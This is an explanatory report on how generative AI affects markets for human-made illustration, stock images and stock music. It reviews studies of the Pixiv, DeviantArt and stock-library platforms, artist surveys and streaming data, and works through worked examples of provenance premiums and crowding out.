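# Human-made art and human purpose when generative AI makes creative work abundant

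## How creative markets work and what generative AI changes

Generative AI is software that produces new pictures, music, text or video from a request, usually typed in ordinary language. Its developers train it on very large collections of existing work, most of it made by people. In seconds, and at almost no cost per item, it can produce many of the things that illustrators, photographers, composers, translators and novelists sell for a living. Much of the output passes for human work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a test from late 2024 in which a blogger posted fifty pictures and asked readers which ones a person had made. The median score among more than 11,000 participants was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

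How this affects the people who make such work depends on how they sell it and what their customers think they are buying.

### Commissions, stock libraries and unique works

In a commission, a client pays a maker to produce a particular thing, such as a book cover, the photographs of a wedding or the translation of a contract. Of the 342 illustrators who described their pricing for *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026), a survey by the British design magazine Creative Boom, 174 charged a fee for the whole project and only 41 charged by the day. Many also charge for use through a licence, so a drawing costs more on packaging sold worldwide than on a band's T-shirt. The maker keeps the rights when a licence ends, but assigning the copyright transfers them permanently, according to the University of South Australia library's guide for creators. Because client and maker agree the payment before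 the work exists, competition affects commissioned artists through lower fees or fewer commissions. Almost half of UK illustrators have lost work to generative AI, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026), a report on a survey by the illustrators' trade association.

In stock libraries, the photographer or composer makes the work first, then uploads it to a catalogue and waits for somebody to license it. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, describe a platform with almost half a billion images and videos, where businesses, bloggers and journalists pay a monthly subscription for a set number of items. The platform charges the same for every image and passes 33% of the net price to its maker, so a customer who pays $30 a month for ten pictures earns each picture's maker about a dollar. In their data, 73% of the images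 had never sold. Since sellers cannot cut the price, more competition means a smaller chance of selling at all.

Collectors buy unique works, or works in small numbered editions, through galleries, at auction or from the artist. They pay for both the object and its attribution. If experts decide that a painting is by a pupil rather than the master, its price can collapse even though the painting itself hasn't changed. For the same reason, a perfect reproduction sells for a tiny fraction of the original's price.

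Plenty of creative income falls between these types. A self-published novel is like a stock picture because the author finishes it before any customer appears and sells copies at a list price, but readers also follow authors they like. On Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, illustrators take paid requests, sell monthly subscriptions to further work and use free posts to attract an audience for both (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*).

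### A usable picture, or a picture by someone

Goldberg and Lam's example of a stock-image customer is a journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up a car for an article on high petrol prices. Any clear, lawful picture of the scene will do. A shop that wants background music or a manufacturer that wants its manual in Portuguese also just needs something usable. For these buyers, a machine's version competes with a person's on price, speed and adequacy. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, call such output a "good-enough" substitute, meaning that it suffices for the purpose even though it may not equal expert work.

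Other buyers want the work of a particular person. A fan who asks a favourite illustrator to draw her dog would not accept a better drawing by somebody else, let alone by a program. Still others want a human maker but don't mind which one, such as a couple who prefer a hand-painted wedding invitation to a generated one. Much of the hope that human work will keep its value rests on this last group, because attachment to particular artists mostly helps those who are already well known.

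Buyers may or may not care who made a work, whether they commission it or buy it from a stock library. Companies commission icons and diagrams without caring who draws them, while a picture editor may search a stock library for work by one photographer she trusts. Two illustrators who both live on commissions can therefore face very different competition from the same AI software.

### When an acceptable substitute costs almost nothing

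Cheap substitutes affect at least four quantities, which need not move together: prices, human makers' sales, total sales and the number of sellers. Where sellers set their own prices, prices tend to fall, which draws in new buyers, such as a hobbyist who could never afford a portrait of his game character. Human makers lose some existing customers to AI but may gain some of the new ones. New sellers enter because production has become easy, while some existing sellers leave.

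Even total sales can rise or fall when AI images enter a market. In Goldberg and Lam's model, the result depends on how much less AI images cost to produce than conventional ones, and on how much buyers like each kind on average. If the cost advantage is big enough, AI sellers enter even if buyers like their pictures somewhat less. The wider choice attracts buyers, but mediocre pictures make it slower to find a good one. If the slower search outweighs the wider choice, buyers leave and the market shrinks, even though pictures are cheaper to make. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) calls this clutter "information pollution", arguing that human attention stays scarce even when content is abundant.

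A creative market can grow while sales of human-made work fall. Suppose a stock library licenses 1,000 pictures a month, all by human photographers, and pays the maker $1 for each. It then starts accepting AI pictures. A year later it licenses 1,400 pictures a month, 700 of them by human photographers.

| Per month | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures licensed | 1,000 | 1,400 | +40% |
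| Made by photographers | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Made with AI | 0 | 700 | |
| Paid to photographers at $1 a picture | $1,000 | $700 | −30% |
| Paid to photographers if the rate also falls to 50 cents | $1,000 | $350 | −65% |

The library can have record sales while its photographers sell less. The table doesn't show how the loss is spread among individual photographers. If 100 photographers shared the original sales and 30 of them give up, the remaining 70 each sell as many pictures as before, and a survey of working photographers would find no decline. If all 100 stay, each sells 30% fewer pictures. The example also assumes that human sales would have held steady without AI. If they would have risen to 1,100, the loss would be 400 pictures, not 300. Economists call a fall in human production or sales "crowding out" when competition from AI causes it, but the cause is hard to establish.

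Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied self-published fiction in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They ran AI-detection software over the full text of 14,419 genre novels published from January 2023 and matched them to daily Amazon sales up to June 2026. Over the period, the number of titles with sales each quarter multiplied by about 19, but the money they brought in multiplied by only about 9. These multiples are large partly because the sample contained almost no books at the start and filled up as authors published more. A fairer comparison uses each book's pre-orders and first ninety days on sale. On that measure, even among books with no detected AI text, revenue per selling title fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight genres.

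Those books' share of all copies sold in the sample fell from nearly 100% in early 2023 to about 60% by the second quarter of 2026. About half of the other 40% belonged to books in which the software attributed no more than a quarter of the text to AI, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI wrote 40% of the novels sold. Total sales also grew, so authors who avoid AI did not necessarily sell fewer copies even though their share fell. The fall in revenue per title is better evidence of pressure on them, but it is not enough to separate the effect of AI from that of an increase in the number of human authors.

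### Separating the effect of AI from everything else

Studies of AI's effect on creative markets usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to AI with the change in a similar group that was not. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) applies this method to an unusually clean case. In October 2022, hackers stole and released the anime image generator of NovelAI, a subscription service run by the American company Anlatan. People in China, who had had little access to such tools, could suddenly make anime characters for free, but the leaked model did not help with other styles. The paper compares orders for anime character paintings with orders for wallpaper images on a large Chinese commission platform, before and after the leak.

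In invented numbers, suppose weekly orders for character paintings rise from 100 to 180 while orders for wallpapers rise from 100 to 120. A plain before-and-after comparison credits AI with 80 extra orders. But wallpapers gained 20 without the new tool, perhaps because a school term had begun, so the method subtracts those and puts the effect at 60. The subtraction is only as good as the assumption behind it, that both groups would have changed alike had the leak not happened. Researchers check whether the two moved in parallel beforehand, which makes the assumption more believable without proving it. (In the real data prices fell while orders and revenue rose, so the four quantities did part company.)

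It is difficult to find a comparison group unaffected by AI, and it gets harder as the tools improve. Kim and colleagues compared illustrators on Pixiv with comic artists, because the generators of 2022 could not keep a character's face and clothes consistent from panel to panel. Just after NovelAI launched its generator, AI accounted for about 22% of illustration posts and 4% of comics. If AI also harmed comic artists a little, the comparison understates the harm to illustrators. The design would be hard to repeat in 2026 if that limitation no longer protects comic artists.

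### What a human maker adds to the price

These market figures don't show why anyone still buys from a person. Buyers may find the human picture better, or may not know that an alternative exists. A narrower measure is the provenance premium, the extra money buyers pay for a work because they believe a person made it. Provenance means the facts about who or what made a work and how. If a customer finds two lighthouse prints equally attractive, but would pay $30 for one she believes an illustrator drew and $20 for one she believes came from a generator, her provenance premium is $10. Because the premium depends on her belief, a seller who falsely labels a generated print as human-made earns the same $10 until somebody finds out.

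People also pay for status. A positional good is valued for how its owner compares with others, so not everyone can have more of it. Front-row seats are the standard example, since adding rows to a theatre doesn't create more of them. The original of a famous painting is similar for a collector who enjoys owning what rivals cannot. This motive can accompany a provenance premium, but a parent who pays extra for a hand-drawn portrait to hang in a bedroom is not competing with anyone. McGurk and Khachaturov, who expect verified human work to become a status symbol, also distinguish the two. They reserve "Veblen effect", after the economist Thorstein Veblen, for cases in which a higher price itself increases demand, and they concede that nobody has yet systematically documented such demand for human-made goods in markets full of AI output.

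Psychologists have mostly measured the label effect, which is the change in how people rate the same work when told that AI, or a person, made it. If two groups see the same painting, and the group told that a machine painted it gives it an average rating of 5 out of 7 while the other group gives it 6, the label effect is one point. Chen and colleagues review a large body of experiments in which an AI label lowered ratings of liking, beauty and profundity. But raters don't spend any money, and someone who rates a poster one point lower because of an AI label may still pay full price for it.

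Asking about money directly does not fully solve the problem. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to pay anything. An incentivised bid is an offer in an experiment where the bidder may really have to pay, so overstating can cost her money. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) uses a version in which a participant states the most she would pay to play a small computer game instead of a plainer one. A spinner then picks a price between nothing and a dollar. If the price is below her maximum, she pays the spinner's price and plays the game; otherwise she pays nothing and gets the plainer one.

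Under this rule, she does best to bid exactly what the game is worth to her, because her bid decides only whether she buys, while the spinner sets the price. Suppose the game is worth 40 cents to her. If she bids 60 and the spinner lands on 50, she pays 50 cents for something worth 40. If she bids 20 and it lands on 30, she misses the chance to buy it for 10 cents less than it is worth to her.

### Three questions that need separate answers

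Discussions of human art in an age of AI often confuse three questions: whether human work still sells, whether it sells because a human made it, and whether selling it gives its maker a purpose. Sales records can show the first. The second requires evidence on how buyers respond to the same work when their belief about who made it changes. Evidence on the third can come only from the makers.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, while an AI working alone designed others. In the first of the three studies, players bid an average of 37 cents for the human designs and 47 cents for the AI's. Players did not value the human designs measurably more when they knew a person had made them. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents among players who did not know who had designed which game and 6.0 cents among players who did,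 a difference well within chance. Yet 80.7% of the human designers were at least moderately proud of what they had made.

The test provides limited evidence on the last two points. An AI wrote the code of every game, so the label "human" referred to a person's ideas, not their handiwork, and a buyer who cares about craft had little to pay for. Pride at the end of an hour-long paid session is also very different from a sense of purpose sustained over a career.

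An artist's sense of purpose may not depend on selling work. Kim and colleagues count bookmarks and kind comments among the benefits illustrators get from Pixiv, valued for themselves as well as for the income they may lead to. An illustrator can lose that audience while still getting steady commissions, or find the work empty despite years of steady sales.

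## Illustration and stock images

Usable image generators became available to the public in the second half of 2022, and within months several large picture websites had started accepting AI images or filled up with them. Economists have used this sudden change to measure what happened to people who were already selling or posting images there. Most of their data end in 2023 or early 2024, so the results reflect competition from generators much weaker than those of 2026.

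### A stock library lets AI in

The stock library that Goldberg and Lam studied announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images, and it began to do so six months later. Because of copyright worries, it excluded one large category, pictures that show real brands or illustrate the news. A search for "tennis ball" could therefore return AI images, while a search for Starbucks or Chanel could not.

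Goldberg and Lam treat each search term as a small market. They collected 1,841 terms, with about 3.3 million images by 62,000 contributors, and compared the ordinary terms with 395 brand names before and after the change. Sellers had to label any picture made even partly with AI. These labels are more trustworthy than most because the platform suspended the account of anyone it caught lying and removed all their pictures. Sellers also had little to gain from lying, since every picture sold at the same price.

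The brand names are a useful comparison group, though not a close match. Before the change, 82% of new pictures under brand names sold, against 24% under ordinary terms. Photographers driven out of the market for tennis ball pictures might also have switched to shopfronts, which would enlarge the comparison group and exaggerate the fall under ordinary terms. Goldberg and Lam reran the analysis with more weight on brand markets whose pictures least resembled the ordinary ones, and the results hardly changed.

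Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, an article for Stanford's business school, reported that new images rose by 78% and total sales by 39%. The paper's introduction gives the same figures, but they are raw coefficients from a logarithmic scale. The coefficient of 0.786 for new images means they multiplied by about 2.2, a rise of 119%, and the 0.39 for total sales means a rise of 48%.

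Goldberg presented a revised version at Northwestern University in May 2026. Its abstract, on the page for the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), gives new estimates. The table compares them with the 2025 results, with the logarithms converted.

| Change relative to brand-name markets | 2025 paper | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +119% | +136% |
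| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers, all | +88% | +47% |
| Active sellers of images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

Every row shows a change in the same direction in both versions, and the fall in sales of conventional pictures is consistently around 30%. The growth in total sales is much less certain. The data showed whether a picture had ever sold but not when, so the 2025 paper assigned each sale to the month in which the picture appeared. When the sales were spread over later months instead, the rise in total sales shrank to about 13%, while sales of conventional pictures still fell by about a third.

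In the six months between the announcement and the first AI pictures, the number of conventional sellers uploading work fell by 16% and their output fell by 14%. Sellers may have left because they expected to lose to AI or resented the policy. Customers may also have begun to generate their own pictures, although Goldberg and Lam think this less likely because stock buyers pay largely for clear sourcing and copyright. Some of the missing sellers may not have left, since a photographer who switched entirely to AI is no longer counted as a conventional seller.

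Goldberg's interpretation, in Waikar's article, is that "the good ones stay and the bad ones leave." To measure quality, he and Lam trained software to predict from a picture's content whether it would have sold before AI arrived. The average score of conventional pictures rose slightly, which is consistent with weaker sellers quitting. But sales of these pictures also became concentrated among fewer sellers, and the 2025 paper concludes that some of those who left had held a meaningful share of their market.

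Sales of conventional pictures fell by roughly 30% both in markets that mostly show people and in other markets. Pictures of people might have been expected to face less competition from AI, because the library requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, which is awkward when a generated face happens to resemble somebody. Output of conventional pictures did fall less in those markets, by 17% compared with 23% elsewhere.

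The paper's warning that small niche markets are "particularly at risk" also fits poorly with its estimates. AI production grew fastest in those markets, but sales of conventional pictures fell by about 23% in the smaller half of the markets, compared with 38% in the larger half.

### Why total sales can rise while photographers sell less

Goldberg and Lam explain these opposite movements with a model of how buyers search. A buyer first decides whether a visit to the library is worth the trouble. If she goes, she looks at one picture, chosen at random, and buys it if it suits her. The appeal of a visit is

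(m_N ρ_N + m_G ρ_G) / (m_N + m_G) + β (m_N + m_G)

where m_N and m_G are the numbers of conventional and AI pictures, ρ_N and ρ_G are the chances that a picture of each kind suits her, and β is the value of a larger choice. The fraction is her average chance of finding something suitable. She visits if the total exceeds her personal cost of searching.

Suppose the library has 100 photographs, each with a 50% chance of suiting a buyer, and each picture adds 0.002 to the appeal of a visit. The appeal is then 0.5 + (100 × 0.002) = 0.7. If 1,000 potential buyers have search costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the 700 with costs below 0.7 visit, and half of those, 350, buy.

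Now AI sellers add 100 pictures, each with only a 40% chance of suiting a buyer. The average chance drops to 45%, but the value of choice doubles to 0.4, so the appeal rises to 0.85 and 850 buyers visit. Half of them land on a photograph, and half of those buy it, so the photographers make about 212 sales and the AI sellers make 170. Total sales rise by 9%, while the photographers' sales fall by 39%. Their pictures are as good as before, but buyers now divide their searches among twice as many pictures.

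With a smaller β, the market shrinks, an effect Goldberg and Lam call congestion. If each picture adds only 0.0002, the appeal falls from 0.52 to 0.49 when the AI pictures arrive, and total sales fall from 260 to about 220.

The real library avoided that outcome, since its total sales rose. It also did not reach the model's best outcome, in which buyers like AI pictures so much that every remaining seller finds customers more easily. Real buyers type keywords and see ranked results instead of searching at random, so a library with better search could take in more AI pictures before buyers gave up.

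It is somewhat unclear how much the AI images widened the choice. The 2025 paper found that they added variety, but the abstract published by the Ryan Institute on Complexity adds that they cluster in a narrow range of content, which may limit their value, and that conventional sellers have moved into niches.

### Choosing between labelled pictures at the same price

When a stock library charges the same price for all pictures, its revenue doesn't show whether some buyers would pay more for human-made ones. A magazine that would pay $2 extra for a photograph by a person pays the same as a magazine that doesn't care.

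Buyers could see the AI labels and use a filter for AI images, and AI pictures had no price advantage. After the change, the share of new pictures that sold fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 5.6 points for conventional pictures. The two rates stayed close together, which implies that labelled AI pictures sold about as readily as conventional ones. If buyers had avoided pictures with the AI label, the overall rate would have been well below the conventional one.

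That doesn't mean the provenance premium is zero. A charity might pay $5 for a certain picture of a street market if a person had made it but $4 if AI had, a provenance premium of $1. If the best photograph on offer is worth only $3 to the charity, it will still choose the AI picture. Its choice shows only that the premium was smaller than the AI picture's other advantages. Some buyers may also have avoided AI for legal reasons rather than because they cared who made a picture.

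For businesses that need an illustration for a web page, any premium for human-made pictures was too small to protect the average human seller, even when AI pictures sold at full price. Goldberg and Lam doubt that separate prices for AI and human pictures would help, because cheaper AI pictures would attract more buyers and more expensive ones would encourage people to make more of them. Experiments on how labels change ratings mostly ask people to judge a picture as art, but a company choosing a header image has different concerns.

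### Fewer posts on Pixiv and DeviantArt

Kim and colleagues followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted on Pixiv, the Japanese art site, before NovelAI launched its image generator in October 2022. The launch cut illustrators' uploads by an average of 10.1% relative to comic artists' through March 2023, when the data end. The fall was 14.3% for commercial illustrators, those who linked most of their posts to sites where they sold work, and 9.4% for the rest.

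The most prolific 1% of illustrators posted about 15% less, while the least productive half posted about 7% more. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. They also point out that earlier studies probably overstated the average effect because they looked only at successful artists.

The study could not observe income, which need not have fallen with uploads. It did observe attention through bookmarks, which Pixiv users add to save pictures to a personal collection and which the site dates. New bookmarks per illustration fell by roughly 30% relative to comics. The drop was largest for the games, cartoons and other franchises with the most new AI pictures relative to earlier human output. Uploads also tended to fall more for those franchises, though that pattern is weaker and could be due to chance.

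A small number of people posted much of the AI illustration. Newcomers who worked mainly with AI each posted about 15 illustrations a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists switched mainly to AI. The illustrators most exposed to AI used fewer of the descriptive tags that AI users favoured, such as hair colour or clothing, and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. An illustrator who had drawn only Pokémon might add Naruto to avoid depending on one crowded subject.

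These results all depend on using comic artists as the comparison group, but comic artists were also partly exposed to AI. If the harm is proportional to AI's share of posts, about 22% for illustrations and 4% for comics, the comparison captures only 18 of the 22 points, and the true fall in uploads would be closer to 12% than 10%. The bookmark result is also weakened by an unusually large Tokyo fair for self-published comics, which disrupted the pattern in August 2022, before NovelAI's launch.

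Comics would make a much poorer comparison group today, because image models have become far better at keeping a character consistent. If AI now cut illustrators' uploads by 30% and comic artists' by 25%, the same comparison would show a fall of only about 7%, which could be misread as a sign that the damage had eased since 2022. The improvement in image models doesn't invalidate the original estimate.

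Artists on DeviantArt, one of the largest art websites, had a more specific grievance, because in November 2022 the site launched its own generator, DreamUp, and by default included every artwork on the site in the training data. It reversed the default after two days, but by then many artists had stopped posting or closed their accounts. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts. The site had featured work by all of them, and none of them used AI. The digital artists posted 21% fewer works than they would have if their output had followed the same trend as the craft makers'.

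Lin then checked whether the artists were making less work or only posting less of it on DeviantArt. Among 1,467 artists who also had professional Instagram accounts, the digital artists' posts on DeviantArt fell by 24%, while their posts on Instagram showed no clear change. Artists who had stopped drawing should have posted less on both sites. The Instagram estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about 18%, so the artists may have produced somewhat less, but most of the decline on DeviantArt looks like a protest against the site or a precaution against copying. Lin cites similar behaviour on the Chinese site LOFTER, where artists posted 40% to 50% less after the site introduced a generator and didn't go back to posting as they had before when it removed the tool.

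Protest explains the Pixiv results less well. NovelAI was another company's product, and anger about AI in general wouldn't explain why Pokémon pictures lost more bookmarks than pictures from less crowded franchises. Lin found no clear fall in views per work on DeviantArt, but used totals collected long after posting, whereas Kim and colleagues counted new bookmarks each month. Lin's artists were also successful enough for the site to have featured them, and some of their followers probably searched for them by name. It seems likely that AI pictures took attention from many illustrators on Pixiv, while a well-established group on DeviantArt withheld work mainly for other reasons.

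### Cheaper commissions, and many more of them

The most positive result in this literature comes from the Chinese commission platform. After hackers leaked NovelAI's model, the average price of anime character paintings fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%, all relative to wallpaper images. Zhang and colleagues report these changes as 64%, 121% and 56%, but those figures are again logarithmic coefficients. Read as ordinary percentages, they would be inconsistent, because a 64% lower price and 121% more orders would reduce revenue by about a fifth.

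The study uses the bottom of the price range that each customer posts on the platform, so its prices are opening offers, not final payments. Only about a third of the orders led to a finished picture. Among those, offered prices fell by 39% and revenue roughly doubled.

Part of the fall in the average came from new customers with small budgets. The platform gained about 130 personal orders a week and 37 commercial ones. Offers for commercial work fell by only about 9%, so an illustrator with business clients may have noticed little. Higher total revenue also doesn't mean that artists were better paid for their time. An artist who earns 47% less per picture has to finish nearly twice as many to keep the same income. That means much longer hours unless AI does about half the work, and the data don't record which artists used AI.

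Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of completed orders afterwards, which rules out an immediate takeover by newcomers with AI. But that figure covers less than five months, and the whole study compares just one category of picture with one other. Anything else that made anime portraits more popular that winter would look like an effect of AI. The reported statistical precision doesn't rule this out, because it comes from following the same two categories for many weeks.

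It is still plausible that commissions grew while photographers lost stock sales. Someone who wants a portrait of her own game character usually wants changes, such as a longer coat, a different expression, or the scar on the other cheek. Zhang and colleagues argue that the AI of 2022 was bad at small revisions, so customers still needed an artist. That advantage for artists has since shrunk. By March 2025, as Kim and colleagues note, OpenAI's GPT-4o could redraw a customer's existing picture in another style, and a million people joined ChatGPT within an hour during the craze that followed.

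### Pay statistics and artists' own accounts

Studies of single websites can't show whether artists earn less overall, because a photographer who loses stock sales may photograph more weddings. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025; published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026) uses US wage and employment data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations by their exposure to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that such a model could perform or help with. In a post for the polling company Gallup, *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis puts exposure at about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for animators and special effects artists, and 0.04 for dancers.

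Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall measurably relative to the others, and some estimates were slightly positive. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the analysis. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis writes that hours worked changed more clearly than earnings. If artists work longer for the same money, their hourly pay has fallen. However, hours began to rise in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

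Makridis calls the findings cautiously optimistic, but said in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), an article from his own university, that the standard errors were high and that the data capture only the early days of the technology. A more basic problem is that the exposure scores concern language models, while illustrators compete mainly with image generators. An occupation that involves little text can score low and still be losing customers to AI pictures. The study would then put some of the hardest-hit artists in its comparison group.

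Artists' own accounts are much gloomier. In a survey by the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, 58% of respondents said they had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*. They also reported licensing 65% fewer commissioned images. About 600 of some 3,000 members (20%) replied, so roughly 350 people reported losing work. The share of all members who lost work could therefore range from 12%, if none of those who didn't reply had lost work, to 92%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell the true figure from the survey alone.

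The same article gives an average loss of £34,900 a person. It prints the total loss as "£1,012 million", evidently a misprint for about £1 million, since it converts the sum to $1.4 million. Dividing the corrected total by the average gives 29 people, so the average seems to come from a few photographers who put a figure on their losses. Those with large losses may have been the most willing to do so. Respondents as a whole, however, reported that their income had risen by 10% in a year.

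The photographers' association is one of five bodies behind a report on AI and creators' rights. The others represent illustrators, authors, musicians and performers. According to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, a news article with the same title as the report, the report draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators and describes cancelled commissions, disappearing jobs and unlicensed use of their work. It also campaigns for the British government to require consent and payment for training data. People with a grievance are more likely to contribute to such a report, though its campaigning purpose is no reason to disbelieve those who did.

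A larger sample doesn't remove this bias. Suppose 30% of illustrators have lost work to AI, and they are twice as likely as the others to respond to a survey. Then 46% of the replies will report lost work, whether there are 100 replies or 10,000. For the same reason, successive surveys don't reliably show a trend. CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse*, an article from a picture agencies' association, cites a Society of Authors survey in which 26% of illustrators had lost work by early 2024. The photographers' association later reported 58%. AI probably did take more work in between, but the surveys can't show how much more, because different organisations questioned different professions.

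The surveys and the pay data also measure different things, so both can be right. An illustrator who loses three commissions to AI and finds four elsewhere will truthfully report in a survey that she lost work to AI, even if her annual earnings rose. She may not know why a client stopped hiring her. Some clients who mention AI have just cut their budgets, while others switch to AI without telling anyone.

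Wage statistics miss other losses. The US payroll figures leave out freelancers, who make up much of the profession. The census survey includes them, but it stops counting illustrators as artists once they switch to other work, and their departure can raise the average for those who remain. An average across many artistic occupations can also hide a collapse in one of them. The American figures stop in 2024, while the British surveys describe the market after image generators had improved for two more years. To settle the matter, a study would have to follow the incomes of the same illustrators from before 2022, including those who have since stopped drawing for a living.

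## Stock music

Stock music, also called production or library music, is ready-made music that libraries license for other people to use in their work. It plays in quiz shows, adverts and cooking videos, and in hotels during breakfast. As with stock pictures, most clients want something suitable rather than the work of a particular person, so AI companies should be able to win them easily. But a composer can earn money from a single track in several ways, sometimes for years, and AI affects each kind of payment differently.

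### How a library track earns money

A film-maker who needs one piece of music can buy a single licence, called a sync licence because it lets the client synchronise the music with pictures. As in illustration, the price usually depends on the use. The library and the composer divide the fee according to their contract. A YouTube channel that needs new music every week is more likely to pay a monthly subscription to use anything in the library's catalogue.

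In a buyout, the library pays the composer once and keeps whatever the track earns afterwards, though contracts differ on whether that includes broadcast royalties. When a programme airs, its producer lists the music on a cue sheet, and a collecting society uses these lists to divide up what broadcasters have paid. Britain's society is PRS for Music, which represents more than 180,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, according to its *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music*. Many broadcasters pay a negotiated annual fee for a society's whole repertoire, so a composer's payment depends on her share of airtime. Ten seconds of unremarkable music in a daily quiz show can therefore earn more than a beautiful track in a film that few people watch.

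Epidemic Sound, a Swedish library with about 55,000 tracks, combines these methods. It owns all the rights in its catalogue and offers composers upfront payments, a 50/50 royalty split and bonuses, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The split evidently doesn't apply to all its revenue, because its cost of sales and purchases of new music together came to only 22% of net sales.

AI music can enter the stock music trade when outside suppliers add generated tracks to a library, when the library generates its own, or when a client generates music instead of licensing it.

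| Composer's income | Suppliers add AI tracks | Library generates its own | Client generates music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single licences | Smaller chance that a client picks her track | Same, and the library keeps the whole fee when its own track sells | No licence, no fee |
| Subscriptions | Smaller share of use | Library keeps more of the subscription | Client cancels and there is less to share |
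| Buyouts | Library can offer less for new tracks | Library buys fewer tracks | Library earns less, then buys fewer tracks |
| Broadcast royalties | Less airtime | Less airtime | Less airtime |

Some of these losses are hard to see. A composer who sold a track outright for $500 loses nothing on it when the library's customers leave, but the library may buy four tracks from her next year instead of ten. If a producer replaces half the music in a series with generated tracks, the broadcaster's annual fee stays the same until the next negotiation, so the collecting society's total income doesn't fall even though composers have lost work. The money goes to the composers still on air.

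Developers have built AI tools specifically for this market. The consultancy OC&C's report *AI in Music Machines vs Musicians* (2026) compares six AI music tools, three of which specialise in background music. But free music was available before these tools. PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) notes that Meta, the owner of Facebook, has offered video-makers a free sound library since 2017. A stock music library that loses small clients therefore hasn't necessarily lost them to AI.

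### Sharing a pool and losing a client

Most public data on AI music comes from streaming services such as Spotify and Deezer, which serve a different market from stock music. Their customers choose music to listen to, and the services divide part of their revenue among rights holders according to plays.

Suppose a service has $1,000,000 to share out for a month in which subscribers play tracks 100 million times, so each play earns one cent. AI tracks make up half of the month's uploads but get only 3 million of the plays, so they earn $30,000 and human creators lose 3% of the pool. They lose it even if subscribers play as much human music as before, because the added AI plays lower what each play earns.

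Suppose a stock library pays its composers $1,000,000 a year, as a fixed share of what clients pay. If clients who supplied 20% of the library's revenue generate their own music with AI instead, its composers lose $200,000 a year, even if the library contains no AI tracks.

| What happens | Left for human creators | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No AI music | $1,000,000 | |
| Streaming: AI tracks are half of uploads and 3% of plays | $970,000 | −3% |
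| The same, but 85% of the AI plays are fake and the service doesn't pay for them | about $995,400 | −0.5% |
| Stock library: clients who supplied 20% of revenue leave | $800,000 | −20% |

Deezer's own figures are similar to those in the streaming rows. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company statement, reports that in October 2026 the French service was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Those tracks accounted for 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of such streams in 2025 to be fraudulent. It withholds royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent.

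Venable (2026), an American law firm, explains that streaming services share royalties by use, so fraudsters who upload tracks and set bots to play them divert money from real musicians. Generated music helps fraudsters because they can spread fake plays over thousands of tracks, so that none looks suspiciously popular. But most streaming fraud doesn't involve AI music. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* puts fraud at 8% of all streams on the service. Even if AI tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fake, they would account for less than a third of the fraud.

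Uploads have also grown without a matching rise in plays. In January 2026 Deezer received 60,000 AI tracks a day and put their share of streams at 1% to 3%. By October the daily number had risen by half, and Deezer still gave the same range. The share could have tripled within that range, but people were clearly not playing AI music in proportion to its supply.

Deezer excludes the AI tracks it detects from recommendations and editorial playlists, which keeps their number of plays down. AI music may do better on other services. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. That share includes people with only one such track among hundreds, and it doesn't measure how often they played it.

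Upload counts have a worse defect for stock music, because they leave out music that clients generate for their own use. Suno, an American company whose software turns a typed description into a song, claims that its users make an estimated 7 million files a day. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media* reports that a lawsuit against the company cites this figure. Deezer's 90,000 tracks, from all generators, equal about 1.3% of that number. People surely make much of the rest for their own amusement, but an advertising agency that generates a jingle also has no reason to send it to Deezer.

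### One library's accounts

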